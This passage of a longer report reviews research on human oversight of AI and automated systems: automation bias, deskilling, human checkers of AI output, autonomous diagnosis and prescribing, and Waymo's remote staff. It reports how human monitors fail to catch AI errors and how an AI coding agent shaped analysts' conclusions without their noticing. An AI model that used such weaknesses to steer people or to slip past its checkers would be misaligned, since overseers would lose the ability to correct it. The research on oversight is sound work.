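In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist Autor and Google executive Manyika blame the tools more than the users. They argue that a machine makes a poor partner if it was designed to do a whole task but can't quite do it. The radiology AI was built to read scans as a radiologist would, but it couldn't take in a patient's history or discuss a disagreement. A radiologist who disagreed with it could only choose between its answer and their own.

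Autor and Manyika contrast an aircraft's automatic landing system with a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight. The pilot still flies the aircraft when using the display, so he or she stays in practice and doesn't have to take over suddenly if the display fails. They say airlines have had fewer costly tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots used the displays than when they used automatic landing.

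Autor and Manyika's argument is plausible, but they overstate their main example. They write that the radiologists' accuracy declined with AI, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change on average. Autor and Manyika's remedy could also reduce the radiologist's contribution. An AI that could use the patient's history would be easier to discuss a case with, but it would also have the information that made the radiologist valuable. They favour collaboration only where full automation isn't yet achievable.

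Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggests nearly the opposite approach. In a discussion summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, he says that a slightly weaker AI may make a better partner if it draws on information the person doesn't already have. The person would then have less evidence to count twice. A hospital that chose such an AI would give up some of the machine's accuracy, so it would need to check that the pair did better than the strongest AI alone.

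Designers can also improve how well an AI signals its own reliability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the separation, the more the human-AI pair gained over the better of the two working alone. This may help explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no general benefit from displaying confidence, since a confidence score is useful only if it is lower when the AI is wrong.

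Conversation may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 1,621 people who received an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. In a second set of data, 667 people who could talk to a chatbot improved even on questions that the chatbot had got wrong on its own. People who were better at working out what information the chatbot had got more from it, and they weren't always the best at solving problems alone. If that holds in professional work, an organisation's strongest experts may not be the best people to keep when it retains only a few to work with AI.

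Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, write that the challenge is now how to structure collaboration between people and AI, no longer whether it will happen. For many decisions, the meta-analyses leave open whether it will. But Berger and colleagues note good evidence of synergy when researchers collect independent judgements from people and AI and combine them statistically, as the weight formula in the previous section does.

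### The score a pair has to beat

Any claim about synergy depends on how researchers measure the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann's conversations come from ChatBench, the study that Kong and colleagues used to test their theory. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o scored 71% alone and conclude that people working with it did better. Kong and colleagues report that it scored 88.4% alone, while the pairs scored 85.1%. The analyses presumably differ in how the model was tested or which questions were counted, and that difference determines whether the pairs did better or worse than the AI alone. It also weakens the evidence from questions that the chatbot failed alone, because a model that does poorly in a restrictive test may be able to solve some of the same questions when a conversation gives it room to reason.

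Measurement error also biases every comparison with "the better of the two" against the pair. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 70%, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 4 points. The higher measured score will average about 72.3%, because whichever scores higher will usually have been lucky. If the two working together also have a true accuracy of 70%, they will seem to lose about 2.3 points on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines this "winner's curse" in randomised experiments generally.

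This bias makes pairs look worse than they are, but it is too small to explain the main findings. If each average is based on 50 people's scores, the bias is at most about 0.08 in Hedges' *g*, while the measured losses were 0.23 and 0.35. The bias can be larger when researchers test an AI on very few cases, and some used only 15 images. But it nearly disappears when one partner is clearly stronger. In the example above, it falls below 0.1 points if the true gap is 10 points, and the measured gap in the fake-review task was 18 points.

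Published studies also lag behind the models. Goh and colleagues' trial took nearly a year to appear, and the 2026 meta-analysis excludes studies that haven't passed peer review. Newer models may be better partners because they can explain more and answer questions. But they are also stronger alone, and pairs have tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. The results show no clear trend over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022–23, but the later studies in the 2026 analysis again show a loss.

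### Rare errors, lasting skill and responsibility

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people who lower average accuracy may still be worth keeping in the loop if they prevent a few disastrous errors. Experiments are usually too small to show whether they do. The physicians in the diagnosis trial completed 244 cases. If an AI made a fatal mistake once in 1,000 cases, a trial of that size would have a 78% chance of containing no such mistake. Researchers could add dangerous cases deliberately, but participants who see many of them in an hour may become more alert than they would be at work.

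Short experiments also measure people's skill at only one point in time. Their participants learned the job with little or no help from the AI, so their scores can't show how well they would do after ten years of relying on it. Autor and Manyika also worry that AI may take over the routine work through which junior doctors and lawyers learn. If skill declines, a pair that does well today could do worse later even with the same AI. The organisation would also have fewer people able to take over when the AI fails.

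Finally, nobody in these experiments was accountable to a patient. The radiologists knew that they were reading past cases, and the physicians worked from written summaries. A doctor who could be sued might check the AI more carefully, or might follow it because departing from its advice would be hard to defend. These reactions would have opposite effects on the human contribution, and the accuracy bonus that some of the radiologists could earn would not reproduce either one well.

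## Studies of people who check an automated system

Many organisations that hand a decision to a machine keep a person to catch its worst errors. Long before modern AI, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people could notice those errors.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

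Taking over requires skills that watching doesn't maintain. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Fine timing fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. This is especially harmful because a person usually takes over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and people gain it mainly by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

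An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must respond to an alarm within a minute has to act without that knowledge.

Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments of 1950. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can copy down figures without taking them in. Office work has a similar problem. If a lending program makes one serious error in 1,000 applications and an officer checks 100 a day, the officer will see an error about once every two working weeks, and may conclude from all the other files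 that checking is a waste of time.

Bainbridge's most basic objection was that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge its decisions. She called this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A loan officer who could never calculate an applicant's risk of default can still see that the program has read an income of $40,000 as $400,000. The objection is much stronger when a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

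Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She didn't conclude that plants should dispense with operators, but she accepted that the system could shut itself down where stopping the process was simple and cheap. Where failures developed within seconds, only an automatic response would do. The most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would hardly ever get to practise on real failures. Bainbridge reasoned from other people's research and did not measure how often checkers fail, which later researchers have done.

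### Following the machine's choice

People whose skills are intact may still defer to an automated system they are checking. The two main forms of automation bias are overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm and following wrong advice. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) cites medical research in which doctors abandoned their own correct diagnoses because the system hadn't suggested them.

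Many expert decisions have no agreed right answer, which makes excessive deference hard to measure. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, dealt with this by varying the advice. It asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

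Analysts matched the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. This is as if the agent had settled 72% of the choices and the analysts' own preferences had settled the rest. Already having an opinion gave analysts little protection, since an agent that leaned the other way raised their rate of switching by 53 percentage points. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect, but its leans on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This last analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated.

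The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a summary by the company that makes the agent, contrasts this result with the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter. Written reasons are weak evidence of an independent check, because a manager who read the analysts' reasons would have found them sensible and concluded that a person had thought the matter through.

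Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst with no strong preference could reasonably accept a good argument. The result shows that an organisation can keep an expert in the loop and still get mostly the machine's judgement, but it doesn't show how many analysts would have accepted a bad argument.

### Skill that people lose or never gain

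The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The main aim is to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the AI switched on, the detection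 rate was 25.3%, also below the original unaided rate, although that difference was not significant after adjustment.

Other changes could explain some of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been the less dangerous ones.

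Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lost their skills through disuse, these doctors still performed 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If attention is the main problem, the loss could appear and reverse quickly.

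A Norwegian trial gives this some support. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
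| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group showed a significant lasting change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when they were tested without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. So the Polish effect may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

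There is little evidence on whether using AI weakens or improves clinicians' skills. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees had better results in later colonoscopies after training with AI, but it covered only six doctors.

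van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, object to treating every such change as a loss. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. In their view this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled periods of work without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* also includes requirements for maintaining competence. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

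Accounting researchers have raised a different worry, that people who learn the job with a system never gain the skill to check it. According to Arnold and Sutton's 1998 theory of "technology dominance", experienced people can choose whether to rely on a system, but novices have to rely on it because they can't solve the problem without it. If they don't learn from using it, they remain novices however long they work. Sutton and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who had worked with a highly restrictive support system were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. Other studies found that people learned less when they used automated tax software.

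Sutton and colleagues also describe a case study of an accounting firm whose junior auditors felt that its system made them more knowledgeable, but the researchers thought the juniors' work looked more like an assembly line. The firm's most experienced people, who reviewed the audits, complained that they couldn't concentrate on the riskiest areas because the system made them sign off every minor document first.

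Two of the three researchers created the theory, and their article mainly collects evidence for it. They acknowledge that the reasons people fail to learn from these systems are not yet well understood. They also report early success with a redesigned system that grouped information as experts do and matched its explanations to the user's level. Its users developed more expert-like knowledge, so the loss seems to depend partly on design.

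### People who judge AI output

AI companies now rely on people to check AI answers on a large scale to train and test models. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied one such task at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each of the same sentences 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed.

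The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

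Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, far less often than the AI, yet sending them well-chosen cases improved the result. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Under this arrangement, no person would have seen those sentences, so even perfect checkers could have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

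Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. People who saw the AI's reasoning, evidence and verdict did much better than unaided people when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. The correct answers were known, so this drop measures automation bias. People who saw only the search results and selected quotations, and still had to reach a verdict themselves, did better than unaided people when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong.

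Even that benefit didn't last in a later round with the same pool of workers. Unaided individuals averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1%. Practice probably explains most of the improvement, although weaker workers may also have dropped out. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3%. An organisation that tests its checking procedure only once could therefore keep using it after it has begun to make better-trained staff less accurate.

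A larger study had less success with routing. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI, recognising unsafe plans and answering factual questions. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer from three people.

Without help, these small committees were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a referee who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78%. Pairing Sonnet with Gemini offered less room for improvement, because the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. This is a reason to keep human checkers even where another AI is equally accurate and cheaper.

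The researchers chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so the 12.7% can't be generalized to work that AI does well. It is also only a potential gain, and both kinds of help they tested reduced it. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

| | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Task divided by Gemini |
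|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right where the AI alone was wrong | about 37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Right about detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people who had help agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. With Sonnet's help, the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A company that tracked only its checkers' accuracy would have missed this drop in their ability to catch errors.

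The way people used the help suggests why. In the deception task, Sonnet listed three answers without showing which one it preferred. When its preferred answer was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer picked the right one. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. However, Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational. They didn't randomly assign people to the conditions, so some of the difference could come from who took part. The Google DeepMind experiments make a real effect more likely, since people showed the same pattern in them when they saw an AI's verdict with its reasoning.

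Shi and colleagues also tried to route each item to whichever party was more likely to be right. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and partner, the best routing rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better party alone. The confidence measures did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 64% for the human committees, whose confidence was measured by their level of agreement.

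Routing probably worked better at Google DeepMind because it was used on a single task, where low confidence reliably marked sentences that people judged better than the AI did. Shi and colleagues applied their rules to very different tasks, including some the rules had not been fitted to. A company therefore needs to test routing on its own cases before relying on it.

### What a working check requires

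Suppose a loan officer sees the program's recommendation before reading the file, has two minutes per application, never learns which borrowers defaulted, and must justify every departure from the recommendation. The officer is formally in the loop, but the studies give little reason to expect many useful corrections under these conditions, all of which the bank could change.

The bank could ask the officer to judge each application before seeing the program's answer. Shi and colleagues propose testing this, and earlier experiments found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. Since the analysts in Anthropic's trial often gave up positions they had already taken, the bank should also record the first judgement and send disagreements to somebody else. But the officer then does the whole job and the program saves no labour on those files,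 so this would be practical only for a sample. If officers judged 50 of every 1,000 applications unaided, chosen at random, they would see about 5% of the program's errors. Most applicants would get no protection from this, but the bank would learn how often the program errs and could correct it.

More time helps people only if they use it to think independently. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, but in Shi and colleagues' data, taking much longer didn't consistently make people more accurate.

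Feedback is harder to supply, because people who check a good program see few errors to learn from. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that fails more often, even if the failures are artificial, so a bank that plants false recommendations in the daily work risks losing its officers' trust in the program. Simulated cases and regular periods without the program provide practice without that risk. Officers should also find out what happened to the loans they approved.

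The power to stop the machine has the least experimental evidence, because none of these researchers gave participants a running system to stop. Workplace evidence suggests that formal authority isn't enough. Sutton and colleagues report that firms increasingly expect staff to justify any decision not to use the system. A busy checker who can approve with a click but must write a memo to refuse will tend to approve. Stopping must also be safe. A bank can hold a payment for a day while somebody investigates, but an aircraft has to keep flying while the pilot works out what has failed.

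## Diagnosis, prescribing and driving without a person deciding each case

People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and some organisations no longer ask them to. A few medical systems now issue results that no clinician has read, and Waymo's taxis carry no driver. The operators still employ many people, so an account of the human role needs to count how much of their work goes into each patient or ride.

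### Tests that no clinician reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore (Digital Diagnostics, *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA’s first ever clearance*, 2018), looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images, making it the first AI system in any field of medicine to get such permission.

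*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Ordinary clinic staff, after four hours of training, took four photographs of each person for the AI. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's layers. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these better images, and the AI was marked against their grades.

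Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist. The AI flagged 173 of them, along with 65 of the 621 who didn't need one. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased people it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of the others it cleared) was 90.7%. Both were above the targets that the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand. The AI flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, so most of the cases it missed were milder.

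Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the study's design gave him little opportunity to bias the results in its favor. The researchers locked the software and set the targets before they began. They also calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the AI had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a grading from Wisconsin. A bigger limitation is that no eye doctors examined the same patients for comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies of other patients, in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

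A specialist still sees everyone the AI flags. The trial deliberately included extra people likely to have the disease, but among the 500 recruited without this selection, 19% had it. At that rate, the AI would refer about 24 of every 100 patients, and seven or eight of those wouldn't need the visit. The other 76 would go home without an expert looking at their eyes. Clinic staff still have to photograph all 100. In the trial, about a third of people needed at least one further attempt, and about a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils.

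The AI also checks for less than an eye doctor would. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI didn't flag six of them because it wasn't built to detect glaucoma. Similarly, Dutch speed cameras can't consider a driver's circumstances, as the officers they replaced could. For many patients, though, the alternative to the AI is no examination, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. A perfect specialist who saw half of the patients would find 50 of every 100 cases, while a system with 87% sensitivity used on everyone would find 87.

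Software for chest X-rays takes over an even smaller part of the work. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports an X-ray by itself only if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The reduction in radiologists' work depends on how many X-rays are normal and how many of those the software can confidently clear. If 40% of a hospital's X-rays were normal and the software cleared half of those, radiologists would still read 80% of all X-rays.

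With both products, no expert sees a "normal" result. A false alarm takes up some of a specialist's time before the specialist corrects it, but a patient whose disease is missed goes home undiagnosed.

### One radiologist instead of two

European breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if AI supported the reading. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) gives the recruitment period as April 2021 to December 2022. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers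 by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

Earlier analyses of the trial had found that AI support cut reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports this result, and HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

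The rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, with about 53,000 women in each group. The difference of 11, which headlines described as a 12% reduction, could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that the AI-supported procedure was no worse, and they succeeded. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the additional detections didn't come with more false alarms.

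A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the human role in each case shrank but didn't disappear. Double reading takes two readings per woman, so a procedure that keeps one reading for everybody can save at most half of them. The Swedish programme saved 44%, which was already close to that limit. To save more, it would have to let the AI clear low-risk mammograms alone, as ChestLink does with X-rays, but MASAI didn't test that. The trial's results also don't show how much of the benefit came from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers and how much came from the marks on the images.

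### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making for prescription renewals" (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The state temporarily relaxed some of its rules so that Doctronic, the health technology company behind the system, could try it.

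The AI has narrow permission to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says 192 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list leaves out high-risk drugs. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the AI verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to give the drug, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. The original prescriber has therefore already made the hardest decision, which is to start the treatment.

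The agreement has doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, although news reports often describe the AI as renewing prescriptions by itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written after the state published five months of results in May, reported that the pilot was still in this phase. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told the outlet there were "still humans in the loop, doctors in the loop".

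The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a doctor wouldn't have. That is a high rate for a system meant to work alone, although some of the disagreements may reflect a doctor's caution rather than a dangerous renewal. The agreement rate may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and saw the AI's recommendations first, which can cause automation bias. The state has started an independent review.

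Like the diagnosis trial with GPT-4, the pilot is too small to reveal rare harm. If it produced 180 recommended renewals from 250 patients and none caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 60.

There is also a dispute over what information the AI should have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since a busy clinician may approve a renewal after a glance, but a family doctor may also remember that a patient fainted last month. Without the record, the AI has that information only if the patient mentions it. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that clinicians responsible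 for medical licensing in Utah say the pilot blindsided them. The state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office about it in April.

### Waymo without a safety driver

Driving differs from these medical tasks because it requires constant decisions. Companies testing self-driving cars usually put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge thought people did this kind of monitoring badly. It failed in 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, instead removed the driver. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

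By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer causing any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024). The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

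Waymo chose the method for comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Many crashes by human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes using a national estimate of unreported crashes, which may not fit every city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

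The two analyses have similar results for injuries overall, but their San Francisco figures differ widely. IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds there, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. Both may be right, because they count different crashes over different years. In Austin, IIHS found that the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the cars are.

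Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would average about three over Waymo's total distance. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). On those roads, though, there is strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Neither analysis supports the same claim about other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

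### What remote staff decide

A Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker when it meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. But not every car is on the road at once. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, which at an assumed average of 15 miles per hour means about 1,600 cars moving at any moment, or 23 per worker.

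These figures date from February 2026. By October, Waymo had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The number of cars per worker has probably changed too, but Waymo hasn't given a newer staff count.

It came out because US Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies about their remote staff. All of them answered, some more fully than others. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives its staff the narrowest role. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's specialists can offer only information or advice, and that a truck that gets no reply will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The letters from Waymo and Tesla are useful to compare because Tesla gives its staff more power.

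| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a session | A request from the car | A request from the car or a rider |
| Choosing a path | Staff suggest one, and the car can refuse it | Staff can advise the car or change its path |
| Moving the car directly | No remote driving. Staff could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training | As a last resort, staff can drive a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, at up to 10 mph |
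| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |
| Number on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |

Waymo's remote staff also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean or occupied. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. None of them watches a car for mistakes. Their answers take seconds to arrive, which is too slow to brake for a child who runs into the road, so the car handles every emergency itself. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

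The usual loop terms don't fit this arrangement well. For almost all of a ride, everyone is out of the loop. When a request comes in, a person enters the loop as an adviser whom the car can overrule, which reverses the roles on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The remote worker mainly helps finish the trip and contributes little to immediate safety. If all 70 remote workers stopped working, the cars should still be able to pull over, but some would stay there until someone came to retrieve them.

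A remote worker who only advises a car can still cause harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. Waymo says its cars are designed to refuse unsafe suggestions, but this one acted on the worker's answer.

### Moved or removed

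David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at MIT, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is a myth. He drew on fields that had used robots and remote control for decades, including deep-sea exploration, aviation, military drones and spaceflight. As the machines improved, people stayed involved but changed where they worked and when they made decisions. Explorers who once went down to the seabed now steer a vehicle from a ship, and a drone's crew may sit on another continent. Even a vehicle that receives no instructions during a mission follows choices its programmers made months earlier. Mindell therefore asked of any supposedly autonomous system who the people were, where they worked and when they acted. He doubted that Google was right to try to remove the driver from the car altogether.

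His argument has held up well as a claim about whole systems. People photograph the eyes, treat the patients whom IDx-DR flags, and respond to the cars' requests for guidance. But the argument is so broad that hardly anything could refute it, since even an airbag isn't autonomous by that standard. It is weaker as a claim about single cases, because many Waymo rides presumably now end without anyone making a decision about them.

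"Moved" also overstates how much of the work people still do elsewhere, because remote workers spend only about 4% as much time on each ride as a human driver would. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is under two minutes a ride, including the time they spend waiting. Each ride accounts for about ten miles of driving, counting the miles between passengers, which would take a human driver some 40 minutes at 15 miles per hour.

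| System | Human work per case before | Human work per case now | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
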